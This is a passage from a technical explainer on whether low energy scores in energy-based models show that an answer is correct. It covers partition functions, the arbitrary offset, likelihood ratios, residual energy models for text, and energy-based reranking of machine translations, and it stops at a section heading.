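# Energy scores as self-verification: does a low energy show that an answer is correct?

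## What an energy score is, and what would make it evidence

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that takes an input and a possible answer and returns a single number, the energy. A lower energy means a better fit. The input and answer could be a photograph and its label, or a mathematics problem and a page of working. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) describe the energy as a measure of compatibility between the two, and define prediction as a search for the answer with the lowest energy. More recent systems apply the same idea to reasoning by producing several candidate answers to a problem and using their energies to choose among them.

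Suppose a model of this kind produces five solutions to a mathematics problem and keeps the one with the lowest energy. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes the energy as "the score that verifies whether a prediction is correct", and *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls its energy model for written-out mathematical solutions a verifier. A more cautious interpretation is that the chosen solution merely had a lower energy than four others, on a scale with arbitrary units. Which interpretation is right depends on what the builders trained the energy to track, and on how often low energies accompany correct answers when someone checks.

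### From energies to probabilities

Write x for the input, y for a candidate answer and E(x, y) for the energy of the pair. The standard way to turn energies into probabilities is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x,y))}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(-E(x,y')).$$

The exponential makes every term positive and gives low energies more weight. Dividing by Z(x), the partition function, makes the results add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to x, including those nobody has produced, and it becomes an integral when the answers are continuous, as images are. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) compares low-energy regions to a valley that a ball tends to roll into. Since the total is fixed at one, lowering the energy in one region raises the probability there and reduces it everywhere else.

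The partition function is usually infeasible to compute. In *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft blog post, Miranda (2026) counts the terms in the sum. With a vocabulary of V words or word pieces, there are V^T possible texts of length T, or about 10^470 for a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and a text of only 100 pieces. An ordinary language model avoids this sum by choosing one piece at a time, so each of its sums has only 50,000 terms. A model that scores whole texts at once can't do this, and Miranda treats its negative energy as a confidence score, explicitly not a probability.

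For some energy functions, the probability doesn't exist. LeCun and Huang (2005), in *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, give the example tanh((y − G(x))²), where G(x) is a neural network's guess at a number. The energy is lowest where y equals the guess, so minimizing it still gives an answer. But the energy levels off at 1 for y far from the guess, so exp(−E) never shrinks to zero and its integral over all y is infinite.

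Most systems therefore work with the raw energies. One method, lowest-energy selection, is to produce N candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. (Language model researchers call this best-of-N; here the score is the negative energy.) The method needs no partition function, because Z(x) is the same for every candidate answer to the same problem. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the lowest-energy candidate is then also the most probable in the set.

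The other way is energy descent, which changes a single candidate step by step:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - \alpha \, \nabla_y E(x, y_k).$$

The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which energy rises fastest, so a small step of size α in the opposite direction lowers the energy. This works only on candidates made of continuous numbers. For text, a system can adjust the probabilities of the possible next words instead of the words themselves. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the two procedures can also be combined, with more steps refining each candidate and more starting points supplying more candidates to compare.

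Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the lowest energy. Descent can stop at a local minimum, and selection compares only the N candidates. Even the text with the lowest possible energy may not give the most probable answer, because many texts can express one answer. Suppose one text ending in answer A has probability 0.4, and three texts ending in answer B have probability 0.2 each. The lowest-energy text ends in A, but B has a total probability of 0.6. Dai and Du note that majority voting over final answers does combine the different texts that end in each answer.

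### The free offset

Take any function c(x) that depends on the input alone, and add it to the energy. For two candidates y₁ and y₂,

$$[E(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [E(x,y_2) + c(x)] = E(x,y_1) - E(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same c(x) to every candidate's energy preserves their order and the gaps between them. The probabilities also stay the same, because the factor exp(−c(x)) multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x), and cancels. So many energy functions with very different values define the same model of answers given an input.

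Two invented questions show what this does to comparisons:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −3.2 (correct) | −2.9 (wrong) |
| Question 2 | −7.0 (wrong) | −6.5 (wrong) |
| Question 2, after adding c = 5 | −2.0 (wrong) | −1.5 (wrong) |

Choosing the lowest-energy candidate selects A for both questions. This is useful for the first question, where A is correct, but both candidates for the second are wrong. Anyone who took −7.0 for a stronger endorsement than −3.2 would put the most trust in a wrong answer. A rule that accepted everything below −5 would accept both wrong answers to the second question and reject the correct answer to the first. Adding 5 to the second question's energies reverses the comparison between the questions but doesn't change the ranking within either one, so the rankings can't be used to decide between the two versions. LeCun and Huang concluded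 in 2005 that, without normalisation, such models suit only decisions that depend on the relative energies of answers to the same input.

The offset doesn't affect the gap in energy between the first and second candidates, but the gap is still not a reliable guide in this example. It is 0.3 on the first question and 0.5 on the second, where both candidates are wrong. Applying the probability formula to just these two candidates gives the lower-energy one 57% on the first question and 62% on the second. The formula divides 100% among the candidates present and assigns nothing to the possibility that all of them are wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the scale of the energies. LeCun and colleagues multiply the energy in the formula by an arbitrary positive constant β, and with β = 10 the same two candidates get 95% and 99%.

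Can training pin the offset down? That depends on the loss, the quantity that training makes small. Jiang and colleagues compare a correct solution y₊ with an incorrect solution y₋ to the same problem, and their loss for the pair is

$$\log\bigl(1 + \exp(E(y_+) - E(y_-))\bigr).$$

The loss shrinks as the correct solution's energy drops below the incorrect one's. Any offset c(x) cancels inside the bracket, so it doesn't affect the loss, and training gives it no meaning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training language models on human preferences, gives the general version of this result for rewards, which are energies with the sign reversed. Under the usual model of paired comparisons, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences between answers. The paper calls this a well-known under-specification.

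The network still outputs some offset for every question. That offset might happen to be lower on easy questions, in which case comparing energies between questions would give some information. Anyone relying on this pattern would have to measure it first, and again after retraining.

A different loss can give the offset a meaning. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) started from an ordinary image classifier, which gives each possible label a score. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one image doesn't change the classifier's output, so they added a second training objective under which the overall level of the scores represents how probable the image itself is. Comparing the levels for two images then shows which image is more typical, but not whether its label is right.

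### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. For an energy and the correctness of an answer, the measure is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{low energy} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{low energy} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

"Low energy" has to refer to a definite event here, such as "below −5" or "lowest of the five". A ratio of 1 means the energy carries no information about correctness, though it may be useful for something else. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence that the answer is correct.

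Suppose that 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones get a low energy, so that a low energy is four times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. The chance that a low-energy answer is correct also depends on the share of all answers that are correct. If 300 of 1,000 answers are correct, 240 correct answers and 140 wrong ones get a low energy, so 240 of the 380 low-energy answers are correct, or about 63%. On a harder set of problems, where only 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, 40 correct answers and 190 wrong ones get a low energy, so only 40 of the 230 low-energy answers are correct, or about 17%. A low-energy answer in the harder set is probably wrong, even though the score separates correct answers from wrong ones equally well in both sets.

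This is why the starting share, or prior, matters as much as the quality of the energy. The prior depends on the generator, which is the process that produces the candidates, and on how difficult the problems are. Estimating the ratio requires answers whose correctness is already known and which resemble the answers to be judged. The ratio also applies to only one event, so a figure measured for "lowest of five" may not hold for "lowest of a thousand".

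People may make three different claims about the solution kept from the original five: that it is the best of those candidates, that it is probably correct, or that it has been proved correct.

The first claim needs only the differences between energies. LeCun and colleagues observe that for a decision, such as which way to steer a robot, it is enough for the correct answer to have the lowest energy, however much higher the others are. But the lowest-energy answer is "best" only by the energy's own standard, and only among the candidates present. If each of five candidates independently has a 5% chance of being correct, at least one is correct on only 23% of problems, so even a flawless ranking would return a wrong solution on the other 77%. With a 30% chance per candidate, at least one is correct on 83% of problems.

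An energy score can show that a solution is probably correct only if a given value means the same thing from one problem to the next. LeCun and colleagues distinguish ranking ("Is Y1 or Y2 more compatible with this X?") from detection, in which a system compares one energy with a threshold, for example to find faces in a picture. They point out that detection requires special training. They also write that raw energies are uncalibrated, with arbitrary units, and that the energies of two separately trained models may not be on the same scale.

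Calibration would fix this. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers scored at 90% confidence are correct. Grathwohl and colleagues tested for this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred categories. Their conventional classifier was right 74.2% of the time but badly overconfident, while the version with additional energy-based training was right 72.2% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. This is a success for energy-based training, but they tested the normalised probability of each label. Normalising requires a sum over every possible answer, which is trivial to compute for a hundred labels but not for whole written solutions. Normalising also wouldn't be enough, because according to LeCun and colleagues, whether the resulting numbers are good probability estimates depends on how the energy was learned from data, not on the formula that converts it.

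Only exact checkers can prove that an answer is correct. For a completed Sudoku, an exact checker confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. Miranda describes the kernel of Lean, a language for formal mathematics, as a hand-built energy function with two values, 0 for a valid proof and infinity for an invalid one. A low energy proves correctness there because people wrote the rules of logic into the function. Software tests are weaker, since a program can pass every test and fail on an input that nobody tried. Dai and Du list such tests as verifiers alongside learned reward models, and they warn that a search can exploit a verifier's inaccuracies. An energy function that a network learns from examples is a learned verifier, and it can be wrong about any given candidate however high the verifier's likelihood ratio is.

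### Four things an energy may track

The word "energy" covers numbers with quite different meanings, because the training decides which candidates end up low. So the answer to the question about the five solutions depends on which of these the energy was trained to track:

- Likeness to human text. Training lowers the energy of passages that people wrote and raises the energy of passages from a language model. A low energy then suggests that a person could have written the solution. People also write confident mistakes, and a fluent solution with a slip in its fourth line looks much like human work.
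- An automatic quality metric. In machine translation, for instance, some metrics score a translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference translation, and training can make the energies follow the metric's ordering. A translation that loses the word "not" keeps nearly all of its overlap.
- Closeness to a training target. The target may be the next word of a text, the clean version of a noisy image or the filled-in grid of a puzzle, and training shapes the energy so that its low points lie near the target. "Near" can still be wrong. In *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) a Sudoku counts as solved only when all 81 cells are right, and a grid with 80 right cells is very close to the target. LeCun and Huang describe a simple case that is worse: the energy is half the squared distance between y and the network's own guess G(x). Its minimum is always at the guess, and the energy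 there is always zero, whether the guess is right or wildly wrong.
- A correctness label. Jiang and colleagues mark each training solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer, and training pushes the correct ones below the incorrect ones. Of the four, this target has the most direct connection to the question. The label covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

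An energy with one of the first three targets can still have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for correctness, but only through a correlation that depends on the generator. If a weak generator's wrong solutions tend to be garbled, an energy that tracks likeness to human text will separate them from the right ones quite well. The same energy function will have a ratio closer to 1 for a stronger generator whose wrong solutions read as smoothly as its right ones. Training on correctness labels reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, because the network has only learned to recognise the kinds of mistakes in its training set.

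## Residual energy models: reranking text by how human it looks

Early work on reranking the output of large neural language models scored text by how closely it resembled human writing. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) drew thousands of continuations of a passage from a language model and used an energy to choose one. A companion paper by largely the same people, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), tested how well such an energy can tell human text from the output of generators not used in its training.

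An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and never revises. In training it continues text that people wrote, but when generating, it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A network that takes the finished passage as input could detect some of the resulting errors, such as a phrase repeated three times. But normalising a whole-text model is infeasible, and the usual method of training one from scratch requires sampling text from the model itself, which is too slow.

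Deng and colleagues get around this by keeping the language model and learning only a correction to it:

$$P(x) = \frac{P_{LM}(x)\,\exp(-E(x))}{Z}.$$

Here x is the continuation, and every term also depends on the opening passage. The language model P_LM stays fixed. Before the division by Z, an energy of 0 leaves a text's probability unchanged, an energy of 0.69 halves it, and an energy of −0.69 doubles it. The model is "residual" because the energy only has to represent what the language model gets wrong. The best versions compute the energy with a bidirectional network, which represents each token using the tokens both before and after it.

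Deng and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work by Wang and Ou, who in 2018 used it with the same training method and smaller networks to rescore the output of speech recognisers. Unlike open-ended continuation of a news story, speech recognition has a right answer, namely the words the speaker said.

### Training the energy to spot machine text

The training method is noise-contrastive estimation, which learns an unknown distribution by learning to tell its samples from those of a known one. The unknown distribution here is human text, and the "noise" is the language model's own output. Each training example starts with 120 tokens from a real document. The 40 tokens that really came next are the positive example, and 40 tokens that the language model wrote in their place are the negative one. The network gives each continuation an energy, and a standard formula turns the energy into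 a probability that a person wrote it:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(E(x))}.$$

Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{LM}}[\log(1 - D(x))],$$

where P_data is the distribution of human continuations. This is an ordinary two-way classifier, so training needs no partition function.

The energy that this objective favours follows in a few lines. A particular text x contributes P_data(x) log D(x) + P_LM(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

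$$D(x) = \frac{P_{data}(x)}{P_{data}(x) + P_{LM}(x)},$$

which is the share of x's appearances that come from people when the two sources are mixed equally. Equating this with the formula for D(x) gives exp(E(x)) = P_LM(x)/P_data(x), and so

$$E^*(x) = \log P_{LM}(x) - \log P_{data}(x).$$

With this energy, the residual model P_LM(x) exp(−E*(x)) equals P_data(x) exactly. The corrected model therefore matches the distribution of human text, given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and a language model that gives every human text some probability.

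The ideal energy of a text is the logarithm of its density under the language model divided by its density in human writing. It is low for texts that people write more often than the model does, and high for texts that the model overproduces. A stock phrase that is twice as common in the model's output as in human text gets an energy of 0.69, even if it is common in human text.

In principle, this training also fixes the free offset. Adding 5 to every energy would make the classifier label nearly every text machine-written, and the loss would rise. An energy of zero means that a person and the language model are equally likely to produce the text, whatever the opening passage. A pairwise ranking loss gives zero no such fixed meaning. This meaning is still unrelated to correctness, though. A variant called ranking noise-contrastive estimation hides one real text among K samples from the noise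 distribution and trains the model to find it. Dai and Du point out that any constant added to the energy cancels in this variant, so it does not fix the offset.

### Resampling, and why it differs from taking the lowest energy

To generate text, Deng and colleagues draw n continuations from the language model, compute the energy of each, and pick one at random with probability

$$\frac{\exp(-E(x_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-E(x_j))}.$$

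The procedure is a form of importance sampling. The weights leave out P_LM because the texts are sampled from the language model, so more probable texts already appear more often. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen texts approaches that of the corrected model.

An invented question with three possible answers shows what this does, and how it differs from keeping the candidate with the lowest energy. Suppose people and the language model give the answers in these proportions:

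| Answer | P_data | P_LM | Ideal energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Popular error | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| Garbled text | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

The popular error has the lowest energy because people write it twice as often as the language model does. Each energy is exactly the log ratio specified by the objective, so this is not a training failure. The energy also usefully ranks the garbled text last. But a user who took the lowest energy as a sign of correctness would choose the wrong answer.

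Now draw 1,000 answers from the language model. About 200 are correct, 300 are the popular error and 500 are garbled. The weights exp(−E) are 1, 2 and 0.4, so the three groups have total weights of 200, 600 and 200, and resampling returns them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. Those are the human proportions. Lowest-energy selection behaves differently, because it returns the popular error whenever at least one candidate contains it:

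| Method | Correct | Popular error | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Resampling from many candidates | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Lowest energy of 5 | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| Lowest energy of 10 | 3% | 97% | 0.1% |

Resampling converges as the number of candidates grows, while selection keeps shifting towards the text with the most favourable ratio. Dai and Du show that, for any score without ties, keeping the best of N is equivalent to reweighting candidates by their percentile in the generator's output, at a temperature of 1/(N − 1). Each extra candidate therefore sharpens the preference.

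Resampling can still improve accuracy. If people got a question right 90% of the time and the language model only 50%, ideal resampling would raise the model's share of correct answers to 90%. But resampling can only make the model as accurate as the human text, so on a question that most people get wrong, it makes the model wrong in the same way.

The example also depends on the generator. If the human proportions stay the same but a different language model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, the popular error 70% and garbled text 20%, the ideal energies become −0.69, 0.15 and 0. The correct answer now has the lowest energy, although neither the facts nor the human texts have changed. With the first language model, correct answers never have an energy below zero, so the likelihood ratio of a negative energy as evidence of correctness is zero, whereas with the second only correct answers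 have negative energies and the ratio is infinite. In both cases, a negative energy means that the generator gives an answer less often than the human texts do.

### Perplexity and human preference

Deng and colleagues tested the method on news articles and fiction. Their first measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to text that people wrote. A perplexity of 17 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely options.

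Perplexity requires normalised probabilities, and therefore Z. In a residual model, Z is the average of exp(−E) over the language model's samples, so it can be estimated. The logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, so the researchers also used an estimator that tends to be too high, and reported the range between the two from 100,000 samples. These bounds hold only with enough samples. For the final token, where a model can check all 50,096 possibilities, the estimates agreed closely with the exact values.

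On the news test set, the results for the 24-layer models were:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Language model alone (203 million parameters) | 14.89 |
| Larger language model (408 million) | 13.92 |
| Language model plus bidirectional energy, about the same total size as the larger model | 12.38–12.42 |
| Language model plus a larger energy network pretrained on additional data | 12.10–12.16 |

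The third row is the fairest comparison with the second, and it shows a real gain from scoring the whole text in both directions. An energy network that processed text only from left to right did just slightly better than the larger language model, at 13.81–13.82.

Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better writing, so the researchers also asked people. Three crowd workers compared two continuations for each of 333 news openings and chose the "more reasonable extension". The residual model chose each continuation by resampling from 10,000 candidates, with the language model restricted to its ten most probable tokens at every step. With the smallest bidirectional energy network, more workers preferred the residual model's text to that of a 12-layer language model on 56% of the openings. With the largest, they did so on 59%. Human text won against the strongest residual model on 55%. The larger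 12-layer language model won against the smaller one on only 47%, even though its perplexity was almost two points lower.

The workers had no way to judge whether the text was true. One opening came from a half-time report on an American football game between the Kansas City Chiefs and the Oakland Raiders. The residual model's continuation praised a pass and then moved on to the Jaguars, who were not playing in the game. All three workers still preferred it to the larger language model's text. This was a reasonable choice between two invented passages, but it shows that a passage can be "more reasonable" without being correct. Neither perplexity nor this kind of preference measures whether an answer is correct.

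### Text from other generators

The energy classifies text as human or machine, so its accuracy can be measured directly. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of human and machine passages, where guessing would score 50%. When the test generator had the same design as the training generator and had learned from the same collection of text, a transformer classifier was right on 92% of fiction passages, 88% of news and 76% of Wikipedia text. The generator's own probabilities, used as a detector, scored between 50% and 57%. The energy network therefore detected defects in whole passages that the generator's likelihood doesn't reveal.

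The classifier coped fairly well with a new generator design, but much less well with new subject matter:

| Trained on | Tested on fiction | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

A harder test used text from OpenAI's GPT-2 language models and web pages like those the models were trained on. When the models chose only among their most probable tokens, a bidirectional classifier trained on the other three collections scored 93% on the smallest model and 79% on the largest. When the models sampled freely, the scores dropped to 66% and 61%, and one of the middle sizes scored 55%. After fine-tuning on output from the same GPT-2 model and sampling setting, the classifier scored at least 95% in every case. An energy that is excellent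 evidence about one generator's text can therefore be close to worthless for another's, even on the question it was trained to answer.

Bakhtin and colleagues also checked whether the texts resampled using the energy looked more human to a separate classifier, trained on text from different generators. It classified 31.8% of them as human-written, compared with 17.8% of the plain language model's texts.

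### Low energy for nonsense

The energy model is trained only on human text and language model output, and it gives strange results on text that resembles neither. Bakhtin and colleagues report that blocks of random text get lower energies than real text. Swapping neighbouring words in a Wikipedia passage, or replacing some of its words, also lowered the energy on average, even though it made the passage less probable under the language model.

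In one case, researchers edited a machine-written biography of an actor, searching for the word replacements that would lower its energy most. Changing five words lowered the energy from 0.77 to 0.00. The edited text contained the phrase "After Health with a degree in edited", yet its energy was lower than the true passage's 0.25.

This happens because the loss is symmetric, so the classifier can succeed by learning the features of either human text or the generator's text. The second is easier because machine text has a simpler structure. The classifier then gives a low energy to any text that lacks the generator's typical patterns, including nonsense that no person would write. This does little harm in the full residual model, because the language model gives the nonsense a tiny probability. The five edits raised the biography's perplexity from 21 to 117. The energy is only meaningful as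 a correction to that probability. A system that edited text freely to lower its energy, or took candidates from another source, would lose this protection.

The energy is therefore better at rejecting bad text than at recognising good text. Deng and colleagues write that resampling mostly reduces the weight of the language model's worst samples. Repetition is the clearest case. After an opening that ended in "a legally binding and", the language model gave a probability of 0.39 to repeating "binding", and the energy correction cut this to 0.18.

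A weak language model causes a different problem, because the classifier then only needs to detect crude faults and learns little about human text. Dai and Du give the same warning about noise-contrastive estimation in general, and advise choosing noise that is close to the data. Resampling can't fix the problem, since it only chooses among texts the language model has already produced.

### Residual energies in later systems

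*Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of correction to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in many positions at once. These models predict each hidden token separately, so they can produce combinations that don't fit together. For example, if a model completing "The largest city in California is ___ ___" gives equal probability to "San" and "Los" for the first gap and to "Francisco" and "Angeles" for the second, it will write "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" half the time.

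The energy corrects this by scoring the whole text at each step. In one version it needs no training at all, because it comes from an existing left-to-right language model:

$$E(x) = \log P_{diffusion}(x) - \log P_{AR}(x),$$

where P_AR is the probability under the left-to-right model. This is the same log ratio as before, with the second language model in the place of human text. In the California example, suppose the second model gives the two real cities a probability of 0.5 each. Both then get an energy of log 0.25 − log 0.5 = −0.69, while the two mixed names get very high energies. The nonsense disappears, but the energy is the same for Los Angeles, which is correct, and for San Francisco, which is not. It can be no better informed than the model that supplies it.

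In the other version, the researchers train a bidirectional network by noise-contrastive estimation. Xu and colleagues' main results are for perplexity and speed, which are sensible measures for a language model but don't show whether answers are correct. At the same number of steps, the perplexity of the generated text improved by up to 49% over the best competing diffusion model, and generation was up to 1.3 times as fast at equal quality.

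*Entriever* (2025) uses an energy in information retrieval to score whether several pieces of knowledge together suit a conversation. It also tests whether a residual form improves on an energy learned from scratch. A low energy here concerns only the choice of source material, and a dialogue system can still write a wrong reply from well-chosen material.

BBox-Adapter, which Dai and Du describe as a residual energy model, comes closer to judging answers. It adapts a language model sold only as a service, whose customers see the text but not the model's parameters or probabilities. A small language model computes the energy. It is trained by ranking noise-contrastive estimation, with desirable responses as positives and the service's own responses as negatives. The service's unknown probabilities cancel out of the loss. To write an answer, the service proposes candidates for the next sentence,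 the small model scores them, and the system extends only the partial answers with the best scores.

The important change is that the positives can be reference answers, or responses that people or another AI system approved. The ideal energy then becomes the log ratio of the service's distribution to the distribution of those responses. If the positives for the three-answer question were all correct, the first language model's energies would be log(0.2/1) = −1.61 for the correct answer and, in the ideal case, infinite for the other two. The training method is the same, but the popular error now has the highest energy instead of the lowest. If the positives were instead the answers that most raters approved of, and the raters shared the popular misconception, the popular error could have the lowest energy again.

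Even with correct positives, the ideal is hard to reach because the positives and negatives differ in more than correctness. Suppose the reference answers come from a textbook and the negatives from a language model with a chatty style. A network could separate them by tone alone, and it would then give a low energy to a wrong answer written in textbook style. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions from the same generator, as Jiang and colleagues do, largely removes this shortcut. Dai and Du explain how BBox-Adapter works but do not report how often its lowest-energy answers were right, so we know from their account what its energy could track, but not how well it does so.

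## Translation reranking: an energy trained to imitate a quality metric

BBox-Adapter uses reference answers as examples that should get a low energy. References can also be used to grade a model's own outputs, and machine translation has long had automatic metrics for this. The best known is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and short phrases overlap with those of a human reference. In *Energy-Based Reranking*, Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020) trained an energy to rank a model's translations as BLEU does, but without access to the reference.

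### Good samples with low probability

The researchers first examined an ordinary translation model trained on transcripts of TED talks. Such models usually generate text by beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step. From German to English, beam search scored 33.87 BLEU. When the researchers drew 100 random translations of each German sentence from the same model and kept the one with the highest BLEU, the score rose to 67.54. For most sentences, the samples' probabilities did not correlate strongly with their BLEU scores. The model could therefore produce translations much closer to the reference, but its own probabilities didn't reliably identify them.

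Choosing by BLEU requires the reference, which doesn't exist for a new text, so researchers call such a selector an oracle. Part of the oracle's advantage comes from chance matches in wording. If the reference is "The meeting starts at nine", then "The session begins at nine" may be just as good a translation, but it shares fewer phrases with the reference. One of 100 samples may happen to match the translator's wording, but nothing in the German sentence indicates what that wording was, so a scorer without the reference can't be expected to reach 67.54.

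### Training on pairs of translations

The translation model stays fixed, and each training step adjusts only the energy:

1. Take a source sentence x with its reference, and draw a set of translations of x from the model.
2. Pick two of them at random, with weights proportional to exp(−E/T).
3. Compute the BLEU score of each against the reference. Call the higher-scoring translation y₊ and the lower-scoring one y₋.
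4. Change the energy network to reduce the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \alpha\,[\mathrm{BLEU}(y_+) - \mathrm{BLEU}(y_-)] + E(x,y_+) - E(x,y_-)\bigr).$$

The first term inside the brackets is the margin, the amount by which the better translation's energy must be lower. The researchers set α to 10. Suppose two translations have BLEU scores of 0.40 and 0.30, expressed as fractions. The margin is then 10 × 0.10 = 1. If their energies are −0.2 and 0.3, the gap is 0.5, so the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The loss is zero once the gap is at least 1. Pairs with very different BLEU scores need a wide gap, while near-ties have little effect on training. As with other pairwise losses, any constant added to the energies of all translations of the same source sentence cancels.

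The temperature T was 1,000. The average energies in the paper are a few hundredths, and dividing them by 1,000 makes the weights in step 2 almost equal, so in practice training compares two ordinary samples from the translation model.

The researchers built two kinds of energy from BERT, a pretrained network that processes text in both directions. The target-only energy takes just the English translation as input, and the joint energy also takes the German sentence.

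Neither uses the reference translation as one of the two candidates. When the researchers made the reference the better candidate in every pair, the target-only energy's German-to-English BLEU fell from 35.68 to 33.75, slightly below beam search. The translation model rarely produces the exact reference, so training the network to recognise it does little to help the network rank the model's samples.

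### Gains in BLEU

At test time, the system draws 100 translations and selects among them by energy. The researchers tested it on nine tasks, two of which (Sinhala and Nepali) had very little training data. They also trained an energy that sees only the translation, not the source, using noise-contrastive estimation to distinguish human text from machine text, as Deng and colleagues did.

| Task | Beam search | Human-or-machine energy | Target-only energy | Joint energy | Oracle |
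|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German→English | 33.87 | 34.47 | 35.68 | 37.58 | 67.54 |
| French→English | 31.50 | 32.00 | 33.77 | 35.02 | 68.43 |
| Italian→English | 32.08 | 32.89 | 34.00 | 36.05 | 71.77 |
| Romanian→English | 33.21 | 32.23 | 34.48 | 37.19 | 73.95 |
| Sinhala→English | 7.10 | 7.98 | 8.62 | 10.47 | 14.71 |
| Nepali→English | 6.07 | 7.36 | 7.26 | 9.82 | 11.91 |
| English→German | 28.83 | 28.22 | 30.82 | 30.97 | 52.14 |
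| German→English (WMT) | 30.13 | 31.42 | 31.65 | 32.21 | 50.89 |
| English→German (WMT) | 28.84 | 29.03 | 29.14 | 30.23 | 45.15 |

The joint energy beat beam search on every task, by between 1.4 and 4.0 points. Other ways of ranking the same samples scored lower. On the first German task, choosing the most probable sample scored 33.98, and adding the score of a separate language model raised this to at most 34.42. Training the energy to rank samples as BLEU does also worked better than training it to tell human from machine text on every task except Nepali, where the target-only energy was slightly behind.

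The joint energy closed only 8% to 11% of the gap between beam search and the oracle on the seven tasks with more data. It closed 44% of the gap for Sinhala and 64% for Nepali, but even the oracle scored below 15 on those two tasks.

### What a low energy predicts

A low energy here means the network predicts that the translation would get a high BLEU score if it were compared with a reference. This indicates a correct translation only if the network predicts BLEU well and higher BLEU scores go with more accurate translations. The experiments tested only whether the network predicts BLEU well.

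The target-only energy never receives the German sentence, so it can't detect that a translation has the wrong meaning. Yet on the first German task it raised BLEU by 1.8 points, about half of the joint energy's 3.7-point gain. Those 1.8 points must come from properties of the English text, so a higher BLEU score doesn't necessarily mean that the translations are more accurate.

To see what those properties were, the researchers looked at 400 sentences, half where the energy's choice did better and half where beam search did. In roughly 30% of the sentences the energy's choice had a different pronoun, and about as many had a contraction or a rephrasing. One change, from "to us, he meant the freedom" to "for us, it meant freedom", was clearly for the better. The researchers suggest that the contractions reflect the spoken style of TED talks. In another test, they shuffled all the words of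 the reference translations, and the energy was lower for the original than for the shuffled version in 90.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the energy tracks fluency, although it wasn't lower for the real sentence in almost one case in ten.

### Wrong numbers and names

A translation that turns 1970 into 1980 is wrong, however closely the rest matches the reference. BLEU treats the wrong year like any other mismatch, including a harmless synonym. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the effect of such errors on translations between German and English. Changing one digit lowered a sentence's BLEU score by 4 to 5 points on average, while replacing the sentence with an unrelated one lowered it by 21 to 23. A translation with a wrong number can therefore make up the lost points by matching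 more of the reference's wording elsewhere.

They mainly studied COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. It agrees with human ratings better than BLEU does overall, but it turned out to be less sensitive to numbers. Changing one digit lowered the COMET score at most a tenth as much as changing one letter in a random noun.

The researchers then tested what happens when such a metric selects the translation. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the system draws 100 translations, scores each one against the others in place of a reference, and keeps the one with the highest average score. When BLEU was the metric, 4.4% of numbers in the selected translations were wrong, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for two versions of COMET. In one case, COMET selected a sentence in which a musician left his band in 1980, although the source and reference both gave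 1970. Retraining COMET on examples with deliberately corrupted numbers and names helped, but its selections still matched the numbers in the source less often than BLEU's did.

The result comes from older metrics and a small translation model, but it shows that a metric can agree better with people on average and still be worse at catching an error that ruins a sentence. Nobody has reported the corresponding error rates for the energies of Bhattacharyya and colleagues. The joint energy could in principle learn to compare numbers in the source and the translation, but the target-only energy is computed from the translation alone, where "in 1970" and "in 1980" are equally plausible.

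### When people judge the selected translations

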